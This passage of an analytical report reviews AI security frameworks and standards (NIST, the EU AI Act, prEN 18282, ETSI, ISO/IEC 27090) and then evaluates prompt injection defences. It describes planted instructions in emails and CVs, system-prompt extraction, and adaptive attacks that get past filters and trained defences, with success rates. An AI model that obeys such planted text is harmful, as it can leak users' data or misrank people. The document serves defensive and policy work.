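Megas and colleagues refer readers to other publications for methods, including ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange and NIST's taxonomy of attacks. Under least privilege, for example, they cite the ATLAS mitigations for agents' permissions. These references make the tables a useful index, but the references have gaps. The draft cites OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications dozens of times, always for its entry on supply chains. It never singles out the entry on prompt injection, which OWASP ranks first.

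Judged by the six questions for actionable guidance, the draft names threats and controls reasonably well and states that a person should be responsible for an AI system's actions. It is weak on how to build and test controls, because the tables give most of them only a sentence or two.

The profile is still a draft. Public comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May, including one on extending the technical content and one on usability. In November 2026, the project's page, under its new name *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". Megas and colleagues warned that significant changes were possible, so a company that uses the priorities now should expect to revise its plans.

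### Control overlays for SP 800-53

NIST is also planning guidance that engineers can apply more directly, in the form of overlays for SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. The catalogue already includes controls for least privilege, monitoring and checking inputs. An overlay selects the controls that matter most for a particular kind of system and explains how to apply them.

For example, an overlay for AI agents might add to the general least-privilege control a requirement that an assistant that summarises mail use a read-only login, with the mail server enforcing the restriction. An auditor could then check the login instead of debating what least privilege means for a language model.

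The Cyber AI Profile doesn't do this. Megas and colleagues list SP 800-53 controls beside each subcategory, but they copied the lists unchanged from NIST's general mapping between the two documents. According to the National Law Review article *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026), the profile is about outcomes, and the overlays will provide guidance on implementation.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAIS)* lists five planned overlays, for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, multi-agent systems, and developers. The file classifier clearly belongs under predictive models. The overlay for the email assistant depends on its design. If it only answers questions, it fits under generative assistants, but if it can send mail, it is closer to an agent. If its developer follows the BSI's advice and splits it into two models,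 the multi-agent overlay may apply.

So far, NIST has published a concept paper (August 2025) and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI (January 2026). It released the outline as a discussion draft and asked for comments by 13 February, before writing a first public draft. The project page listed no later draft as of its 20 October 2026 update.

The outline suggests that guidance for the file classifier is coming. NIST plans to base the overlays partly on its taxonomy, which treats evasion as one of the main attacks on predictive AI. But the outline contains no settled controls for a company to adopt or an auditor to check. Guidance for the email assistant is further behind, since the page lists no outline for generative assistants or agents. OWASP covers the email assistant better than the classifier, because only its list for language models is up to date.

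#### The change from AI to SI

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the overlays project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The change follows an executive order of 29 September, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which instructs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". NIST has not altered documents it had already published.

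The new name could mislead readers. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but NIST now uses "Predictive SI" for a category that includes ordinary file classifiers. The abbreviation also clashes with SP 800-53, where "SI" stands for the System and Information Integrity family of controls. SI-4, for example, covers system monitoring and is not specific to AI. Searches for the guidance may need both the old and new names, because the outline still has "AI" in its title.

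### An audit of the AI RMF and two other frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tries to measure the security gaps in frameworks like these. Five researchers read three documents line by line: the AI RMF, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI. They found 136 "security concerns", which they defined as recommendations or policies that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written. Of these, 78 were in the AI RMF.

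The most common problem in the AI RMF was missing instructions, which accounted for 32 of the 78 concerns. Another 20 involved ambiguous wording. For example, the researchers objected that "acceptable limits" is undefined and that "regular tracking" comes with no frequency or method. These are fair criticisms. A company could call its tracking regular whether it tested its email assistant every week or every two years.

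The study's most striking claim is that the AI RMF "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed". It sounds as if someone had drawn up a list of attacks and found that the framework stopped fewer than a third of them, but the researchers calculated it differently:

1. They rated the probability of each concern on a five-step scale, from "unlikely" to "frequent".
2. They rated its severity on a four-step scale, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".
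3. They combined the two ratings into a risk level. A critical problem that might happen occasionally counts as high risk, for instance.
4. They divided the number of high and extremely high risks by the total number of concerns.

The 69.23% is therefore the share of the researchers' own concerns that they rated as serious (54 of 78). If NIST fixed only the other 24, the framework would be better but its score would worsen to 100%. A document with a single serious flaw and no others would also score 100%. The number can't be used to estimate how many attacks the AI RMF would prevent or to decide which of the three documents is safest.

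The study's figures are also inconsistent. Its breakdown of the AI RMF lists 19 extremely high and 30 high risks, which is 49 of 78, or 62.8%, but its discussion section gives 56.41% for the same measure. Some of the difference may arise because the study describes two ways of assigning risk levels, one using a table and the other a numerical score. One table also swaps the totals for the AI RMF and ALTAI. These problems are a good reason not to quote the percentage to two decimal places, but they don't invalidate the criticisms of particular sentences.

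To make their reading reliable, the researchers first worked independently, and their agreement was high, at 0.88 for the AI RMF on a scale where 1 is perfect. Four industry experts then reviewed some of the concerns, mainly the most serious ones, because a full review would have taken too long. The researchers kept a reviewed concern only if at least three of the experts accepted it. The high agreement shows that several people found the same sentences vague, but the study didn't test whether vague sentences lead to successful attacks.

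The paper's real-world examples don't fill that gap. To illustrate the dangers of the AI RMF's wording, it cites events such as a 2015 data breach at the insurer Anthem and a 2017 leak at the internet company Cloudflare. NIST published the framework in 2023, so neither company could have been following it.

The ICO wrote its toolkit to protect personal data, and the EU wrote ALTAI to promote trustworthy AI. The researchers acknowledge that neither is a security standard, but they included both to show that some organisations are mistaken in treating them as security guides. The warning is sensible, but it is a criticism of how organisations use the documents. The same point applies less strongly to the AI RMF, because the researchers assessed each document in isolation, while NIST expects organisations to use the AI RMF together with its security frameworks.

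### The case for general guidance

NIST deliberately left many details out of the AI RMF so that, as Dhiman explains, it would remain applicable as technology changes. Megas and colleagues give a similar reason for not defining AI in their profile, which they want to be useful "long into the future". A list of attacks drawn up in January 2023 would probably have missed EchoLeak, which depended on an assistant that could search a user's mail and documents. But a company that repeated the Map step whenever its assistant gained access to new data would have had a good chance of noticing the danger.

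General guidance also suits a wider range of organisations. A small firm that buys a finished assistant can't follow instructions for retraining a model, but it can decide who approves the purchase and what the assistant may access.

General frameworks also become outdated, which weakens the argument. NIST issued the Generative AI Profile 18 months after the AI RMF and is now revising the AI RMF. Dhiman sees existing frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, falling further behind AI agents. Companies that lack the expertise to carry out a process also get little protection from it, even though they need guidance the most.

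Guidance can be specific and still last. NIST could require a company to have people who know its defences attack its system, to repeat the test after every major change, and to record the attack success rate and the name of whoever accepted it. These requirements don't depend on a particular attack, so they would have applied to spam filters in 2004 and would apply equally well to an email assistant today. They would also address the audit's complaint about "regular tracking".

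NIST addresses this by putting the details in separate documents that it can update more often. The design is sensible, but almost four years after the AI RMF came out, the profile is still a draft and work on the overlays has barely begun. Until they are ready, a company can use the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 to decide who is responsible for its email assistant and file classifier, but it will have to get the defences themselves from OWASP, MITRE or the national agencies.

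## Legal duties and security standards

The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 let each company decide how rigorously to test its AI system against attacks before launch. The EU AI Act limits that freedom. Its main security duty, in paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires systems that the act classes as high-risk to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks including adversarial examples and model evasion.

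### Which systems the duty covers

The EU AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, not by how easy they are to attack. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list of sensitive uses (Annex III), which Dhiman summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement, migration and essential services such as credit. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I).

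The email assistant is on neither list. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds that software used only for convenience or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. The file classifier probably falls outside both lists too, because recital 55 of the AI Act excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. Face checks like the one people fooled at ID.me with masks and wigs probably do as well, since Annex III excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity.

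If a company adapts the assistant to rank job applications that arrive by email, the assistant becomes a high-risk system, because recruitment is on the Annex III list. The company becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original vendor must then tell the company about known failure modes and give it access for testing. A vendor can avoid these obligations by stating clearly that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system, so it is worth reading the terms before planning such a change.

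### Does the wording cover prompt injection?

No court has ruled on whether "model evasion" includes prompt injection, because the duty does not apply yet. The best clue is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard written to support the article and usually known as prEN 18282. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately from model evasion. But it defines model evasion as any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, which is broad enough to include both kinds of prompt injection.

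Other definitions in the draft also overlap with prompt injection. Data poisoning includes tampering with the data a system retrieves while in use, and confidentiality attacks include extracting a system prompt. Planting a document in an assistant's library to make it reveal its system prompt could fit all of these categories. A provider that left prompt injection out of its security file would have difficulty arguing that it fits none of them.

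Who carries out the attack could matter more, because the general duty of resilience covers only unauthorised third parties. A job candidate may submit a CV but has no permission to set his own score, so a candidate who hides an instruction in the CV plausibly counts as unauthorised. The sentence on adversarial examples has no such limit, though. Article 15(4) separately requires resilience to errors that arise from a system's interaction with people, which would help with accidental injections.

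*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial causes of error from natural ones, such as a shift in the data. It finds shortcomings in the act's provisions on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

### Separate duties for the most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them adversarially and document the tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

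These duties fall on the company that trained the model behind the email assistant, not on the company that built the assistant. Recital 115 mentions theft of the model, leaks and the circumvention of safety measures, which covers jailbreaks. The invoice attack does not break any safety rule, so it would matter under Article 55 mainly if it became widespread enough to be a systemic risk.

Providers can show that they comply by relying on a code of practice that the Commission has judged adequate. However, according to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, such a code gives no presumption of conformity, which is the main advantage of a harmonised standard.

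### How a standard would make the duty testable

"Appropriate" security is not something an engineer can measure. EU law usually handles this by dividing the work. The European Ombudsman traces the practice to 1985, when legislators began to put only "essential requirements" into law and leave the technical detail to standards. It works as follows:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, here CEN and CENELEC, for a standard.
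2. A committee writes a draft and sends it to the national standards bodies for comment, a stage called the enquiry.
3. The national bodies normally hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result.
4. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider may choose not to follow the standard but must then demonstrate compliance another way.

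The prEN 18282 draft uses the five verbs of Article 15(5) as headings and has a separate clause on each for evasion. CEN-CENELEC use "control" more narrowly than most security catalogues do, to mean measures that limit or contain an attack's consequences. The two test cases show what each verb might require.

| Duty | Recruiting assistant | File classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Strip hidden text from CVs | Train on altered malware |
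| Detect | Flag scores that the visible CV doesn't support | Look for series of similar flagged files |
| Respond | Suspend automatic ranking | Quarantine the files and alert staff |
| Resolve | Rescore the affected candidates and fix the gap | Retrain the model and repeat the attack |
| Control | Let nobody be rejected on the score alone | Open files in a sandbox even if they pass |

The draft also has clauses on adversarial testing, how much knowledge testers should assume an attacker has, which events trigger a new test, and acceptance criteria. CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure works, but the page numbers suggest the draft gives limited detail. The clause on acceptance criteria shares one page with four other headings, so it can hardly contain pass marks for every type of system. Measures against evasion take up about two pages, and measures against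 all threats to generative models take up about one.

When a technique is not "reasonably attainable", providers can also use an alternative if they justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible when the research is unsettled, but it relies heavily on the judgment of whoever reads the justification.

The draft standard, prEN 18282, currently gives no presumption of conformity. According to its CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry, the enquiry began on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a temporary measure to speed up their AI standards. It lets them skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave comments for the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If they use it for prEN 18282, the first version could be published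 with known objections unanswered, and providers who follow it could still get the presumption.

### The dates now in force

High-risk systems on the Annex III list were due to meet Article 15 from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for systems in Annex I products to 2 August 2028. It did not change the wording of Article 15. The European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. If prEN 18282 is published on schedule, providers of Annex III systems will have less than eleven months to apply it, and the Commission must cite it within that time for it to have legal effect.

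A system already on the market before the deadline is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, and selling a single unit in time also exempts later units of the same type and model. A vendor could release a recruiting assistant in November 2027 and go on selling it unchanged without meeting Article 15. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. One drawback for security is that a vendor who redesigns an old system to resist injection may bring it under the full set of rules.

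The omnibus also adds to the AI Act a rule already in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Under this rule, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act also matters to the file classifier because it applies to software whether or not it is high-risk under the AI Act, and lists malware detectors among its "important" products.

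### ETSI's baseline requirements

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted the European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) in December 2025 and, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026), published it on 15 January 2026. The standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* names two sources for the European standard, the UK government's code of practice and earlier guidelines from the NCSC and CISA. ETSI first issued the text as a technical specification in April 2025. The standard's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code".

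The 13 principles follow a system through its life:

- **Design:** raise awareness of threats, design for security, manage risks, and keep people responsible.
- **Development:** protect assets, infrastructure and the supply chain, document data, models and prompts, and test.
- **Deployment:** inform and support users.
- **Maintenance:** issue updates and monitor behaviour.
- **End of life:** dispose of data and models safely.

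Each principle contains provisions that use either "shall" or "should". "Shall" marks a requirement, so a company that skips one can't claim to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation. Neither word binds a company that has made no such claim and signed no contract requiring it. The difference matters a good deal for the two attacks:

| Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile input | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs | Check that outputs give users no unintended influence over the system |
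| Permissions | Grant only what the system's function needs, and assess the risk | |
| Testing | Test before release and before deployment | Use independent testers, and retest after major updates |
| Logs | Record system and user actions | Analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches |
| Unsolved threats | Tell the operator, who tells the users | Describe the risk, its impact and what to do |

A company could therefore conform while keeping logs that nobody reads. Retesting after major updates should also be required, not just recommended, since a new model may be vulnerable to injections that the old one resisted.

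ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection only in the introduction, as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software. The provisions cover it indirectly, through the definition of an adversarial attack as crafted input that makes a model produce errors or unintended outcomes. This definition fits both a malicious email and an altered file. The provision on permissions is the most useful for the email assistant. The provision on unsolved threats may be the most underrated. No developer can fully resolve prompt injection, so every developer of an assistant that reads outside text would have to tell its customers that the threat remains.

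The requirement to "withstand" attacks is harder to apply. ETSI does not specify how much resistance is enough, and acknowledges elsewhere that a higher risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies. Operators choose their controls partly on cost and their own risk tolerance, so two companies could interpret the same mandatory requirement very differently.

ETSI handles responsibility better, stating for nearly every principle whether developers, system operators or data custodians bear the main burden. It refers readers to two companion documents for building and testing: TR 104 128, a guide with implementation examples, and TS 104 216, on conformity assessment. A planned report on generative AI is less promising for defenders, since IDM lists its subjects as deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright.

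### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC (2026) published the newest of these documents, international standard 27090, on 14 October after four years of work. It covers security threats specific to AI throughout a system's life and is meant for organisations of any size that develop or use AI.

According to ISO27001security's commentary *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard of the same name covers at least a dozen threats, including evasion, prompt injection, poisoning and model theft. It spends about a page on each, describing the attack, its consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. Further clauses explain how mitigations interact, and an annex maps attacks to life cycle stages and to the assets at risk. A page is enough for a security manager to learn what to ask about prompt injection, but an engineer will need the references.

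ISO27001security criticises the emphasis on detection, because some protections, such as a read-only login for the email assistant, work whether or not anyone notices the attack. The commentary also finds that the standard largely ignores accidents and insiders, so it would help little if an employee pasted in a harmful document by mistake.

ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance and contains no requirements, so a supplier can't be certified against it. A customer learns very little from a supplier's claim to "follow 27090". The standard is more useful within a certified management system, where a company can use it to choose controls and an auditor can ask why the company rejected a particular one. Even then, certification does not replace legal conformity, as Dhiman stresses about voluntary certification in general.

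### What an auditor should ask to see

For most uses on the Annex III list, providers assess their own systems before sale, and only biometric systems may need an outside body. A national authority can later ask for the technical documentation, which must demonstrate compliance with the act. Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity the provider tested. The provider of the recruiting assistant needs to prepare its evidence for both the authority and the readers of those instructions. The ordinary email assistant and the file classifier are more likely to be audited because of a customer's contract or a claim to conform to ETSI's standard.

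Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* has a checklist with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. This is a fair starting point, but an auditor needs to read the reports, because they can record a bad result or a good result against weak attacks.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Evidence that should count |
|---|---|---|
| The email assistant can't forward invoices to strangers | A system prompt that forbids it | Server records of refused attempts during a planned attack |
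| Hidden text doesn't sway the recruiting assistant | A receipt for an injection filter | Scores for the same CVs with and without planted instructions, from testers who knew how the filter worked |
| The classifier resists evasion | 99% accuracy on ordinary files | The share of altered, still working malware it catches, for several sizes of change |
| The results are current | An undated summary | The tested version, which matches the one in use |
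| Someone has accepted the remaining risk | A general risk policy | A name, a date and the measured failure rate |

The first claim is the easiest to establish, because ordinary code enforces the limit. The second requires statistical evidence. If testers plant instructions in 300 CVs, none of them raises a score, and the tests are independent, the provider can be 95% confident that the true success rate for attacks of that kind is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. But if 100 candidates each try an attack that has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

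The calculation also assumes that real candidates use the same kinds of attack as the testers. It doesn't account for someone who invents a better attack, and testing more of the old ones would do little to fix that. The file should therefore record which attacks the testers tried and how long they spent adapting them. The buyer of a file classifier should ask for the same details and then run some altered files through the installed product, because the vendor may have tested a different threshold.

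### Binding rules without a conclusive test

The best argument against making security from prompt injection a legal duty is that tests can show an assistant is vulnerable but can't show that it is safe. A strict duty would forbid useful products, while companies could satisfy a loose one with paperwork. The presumption of conformity makes the paperwork problem worse, because a company that followed every clause of a standard would be presumed to comply with the law even if a new attack defeated its assistant within a week.

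Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of security rather than complete security, and CEN-CENELEC accept in their draft that nobody can eliminate the risk. This leaves it unclear how much security is enough. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes conceptual tests for what counts as appropriate and state-of-the-art mitigation, with stricter controls as the risk grows. These tests could help a regulator compare two providers, but they can't supply the missing measurement of how secure a system is.

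Much of a legal duty to secure AI systems doesn't depend on proving a model safe. An authority can check whether a provider has tested its system by attacking it, whether staff can shut it down, and whether the software blocks the actions it is supposed to block. Companies under commercial pressure are likely to skip this work if it is voluntary, and the people harmed, such as candidates wrongly ranked lower by a hijacked recruiting assistant, have no contract that lets them demand it. On balance, this justifies a binding duty to test systems, limit their permissions and disclose the test results.

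The act applies this duty where it is hardest to fulfil. Its high-risk list consists largely of systems that judge people, and an attacker can corrupt a judgement even if the developer has removed the system's tools. The email assistant that forwards invoices is much easier to secure and falls outside Article 15. For the recruiting assistant, the provider's best option is to show a recruiter the visible text of each CV next to its score and have her decide. If the provider can't make that check work and the remaining risk is too high, a language model is unsuitable for the job under the NCSC's advice.

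## How well the recommended prompt injection defences work

Most of the frameworks' controls for prompt injection filter what the model reads, train the model to ignore planted instructions, or restrict what it can do once an attack succeeds. Determined testers have broken nearly every filter and training method they have tried. Restrictions have held up much better, but they make assistants less useful and don't protect everything.

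### Fixed and adaptive tests

How often attacks get past a defence depends heavily on which attacks the testers choose. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used AgentDojo, a simulated office where agents handle email, payments and other tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. The strongest attack available at the time succeeded in 11% of cases. The testers then developed new attacks for the same agent, and the best succeeded in 81%.

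Many published results come from the weaker kind of test. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) describe a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company and read its customers' emails. They attacked it with 50 prompts, three times each, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. After they stripped the markup from retrieved documents and put tags around each email, the success rate fell to 15%. The figures look rounded, since 15% of 150 attempts would be 22.5. The two fixes stopped most of these prompts, but the paper reports no attacks designed to get around them, so it gives little idea of how the chatbot would fare against someone who knew about the tags.

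Persistence matters too. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, such as an access token, in a chatbot's system prompt. A second AI system tried to extract them, sending ten messages a round and rewriting its most successful ones. After 25 rounds, no defence had given up everything. In longer runs, five common defences reached the study's threshold for a critical leak:

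| Defence | Round of the critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Rules in the system prompt against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Telling the model that the system prompt outranks the user | 247 |
| Repeating the rules after the user's text | 277 |

The order may be partly due to chance, but all five failed. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and benefits from the conclusion that companies need more of it.

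*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest adaptive test, which covered 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used software that proposes an attack, scores the result and improves the best attempts. They also ran a competition for more than 500 people with $20,000 in prizes. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

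Unlike a stranger sending an email, these attackers had plenty of computing power, and their automated search could use a filter's confidence that it had found an attack. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, so their figures don't predict how many real email attacks would get through. The figures also can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different tasks.

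### Detecting and filtering malicious input

The most common filter is a small classifier that screens each email before it reaches the assistant and blocks anything that resembles an attack. Nasr and colleagues tested four of these classifiers with automated attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful attacks read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block a lot of real ones.

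Other filters rely on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent tries the same action both times, the email probably caused it. The automated search still succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% once the attacker knew how MELON worked.

A third approach is to rewrite the email. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (*Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025) tested a "Sanitizer", a language model that copies a tool's output but leaves out any planted instructions. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero. They report "perfect security" on four public benchmarks in their abstract, but their table shows a 16.3% attack success rate on one of them, Agent Security Bench.

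The researchers attribute the 16.3% to flaws in that benchmark, which counts some harmless actions as successful attacks and gives the agent attacker-controlled tools whether or not the agent chose them. When they let an undefended agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate dropped from about 70% to 9.25%. A flawed benchmark can therefore understate how well a defence works as well as overstate it.

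Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded that the public benchmarks were too easy and built harder attacks, some of them adapted to the defence. On AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks, 30% of these attacks got past the Sanitizer. PromptArmor, a filter that detects and removes suspicious passages, let through 75.5%. The adaptive attacker had only ten rounds to improve each attack, so one with more rounds might have succeeded more often.

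#### What a 99% filter lets through

An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a filter that stops 99% of attacks has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

Real attempts are seldom independent. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed 86% of the time, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, apparently because some tasks resist the attack however often it is repeated. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. Conversely, an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

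False alarms are the other problem. Take a million messages, of which 1,000 are attacks, and a filter that detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages:

- True alerts: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- False alerts: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

Only about one alert in 11 flags a real attack, and ten attacks get through. Staff who check the alerts will mostly read harmless mail, and may start to dismiss alerts without looking.

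A false alarm rate of 1% is optimistic. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from 7.4% to 65.9% for five filters tested on safe prompts. At 7.4%, a million messages would produce about 74,000 false alerts, and only one alert in 76 would be real. The filters also reacted to individual words. LakeraGuard's false alarm rate was 58.5% on harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, compared with 9.1% on ordinary safe prompts. An IT department's mail could easily contain such words, for example "override".

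False alarms also keep the assistant from completing ordinary tasks. In the AgentDojo tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, an injection detector cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 83.0% to 41.5%. On τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, the detector stopped every attack, but the assistant completed only 6.9% of its tasks, down from 51.7%.

Nasr and colleagues note that filters are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of the attacks a company receives. But their results count against relying on a filter to protect an assistant that can do serious harm.

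### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks to follow the user and ignore instructions in documents. StruQ trains the model to take instructions only from a designated part of the prompt, and MetaSecAlign trains it to prefer answers that ignore injected text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues raised that rate to 96%. They also beat StruQ in every case they tried, usually with text that imitated a system prompt. This fits the earlier finding that models judge a text's role more by its style than by its tags.

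Tags and reminders also depend on the model, but they don't involve training it. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against each defence, AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1%, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Li and colleagues found a likely reason that trained defences fail. They tested the open models Llama 3 and Mistral, with and without defensive training, on prompts that each contained two harmless exam questions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 without defensive training refused the second question 4% of the time. After StruQ training, it refused the second question 90% of the time and the first only 6%. Its accuracy on the second question fell from 62% to 5%.

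This happens because attacks usually came late in the training prompts, so the model could score well by treating late text as suspicious, without learning anything about the attacker's intent. Ignoring a late instruction from a stranger's email is sensible, but a mailbox owner who asks for a summary and then a list of deadlines may get only the summary. An attack that lacks the signs the model saw in training may also succeed.

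#### Recent models

Newer commercial models do much better on fixed attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

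A harder test gave a different picture. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each:

| Model, with extended reasoning | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 with injection detectors | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with injection detectors | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
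| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 with injection detectors | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The detectors stopped more than three-quarters of the successful attempts against Fable 5.1, but attacks still succeeded in 18 scenarios. The second figure matters more when an attacker needs to succeed only once, for example to steal a password. Sonnet 5 did better than Fable 5.1 despite being released earlier, so choosing the newest model does not reliably improve resistance to injection.

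Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the exact task or get 200 tries without someone noticing. But Gray Swan trained its attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it on Fable 5.1 unchanged, so an attacker trained on Fable 5.1 itself might succeed more often.

### Restricting what a hijacked model can do

Restrictions, such as a read-only login for the email assistant, don't require the model to recognise an attack.

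AgentDojo includes a simple form of least privilege. Before the agent reads any outside text, it selects the tools that the user's request calls for and loses access to the rest. Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared this limit with other defences, using GPT-4o and fixed attacks:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Spotlighting | 71.7% | 41.7% |
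| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 27.8% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 8.0% |
| Limiting the tools | 73.1% | 6.8% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 0% |
| CaMeL (published figures) | 53.6% | 0% |

The Sanitizer's 0% is the best result here, but it rose to 30% under harder attacks. There is better reason to trust limiting the tools, because no wording can make the software restore a tool it has removed. The remaining risk comes from tasks that need a dangerous tool. If the owner asks the assistant to answer a customer, it has to be able to send mail, which an attacker may be able to misuse.

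Simple checks on what leaves the system can also work. Deep and colleagues tested an output filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, and found no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But their scoring looked for the same exact text, so a reply that reworded or encoded a secret would have passed the filter and counted as harmless, as they acknowledge. Exact matching is better suited to things that can't be reworded, such as the address an assistant is sending mail to. Passwords and tokens are safer kept out of the prompt altogether, as Deep and colleagues also suggest.

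#### Human approval

User approval works only if the person looks at what they are approving. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) examined seven AI programming tools in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* One of them, the code editor Cursor, shows each command and waits for the user to click "Run". The researchers found that users tire of clicking and approve commands in batches, so they can miss a malicious command among many harmless edits. The screen may also cut off part of a long command. One known flaw let an attacker change a tool's configuration after the user had approved it.

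Huang and colleagues didn't measure how often people approve malicious commands, so their study can't be used to estimate how much risk approval removes. But the problem they describe is a reason to ask for approval rarely and to show the details that matter. The email assistant could ask only about new outside recipients and show the full address and attachments each time.

### CaMeL and information-flow control

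Information-flow control labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it. Software then checks the labels before sending the data anywhere. For example, a rule against sending confidential data to outside web addresses would have stopped EchoLeak, whatever instructions Copilot had read.

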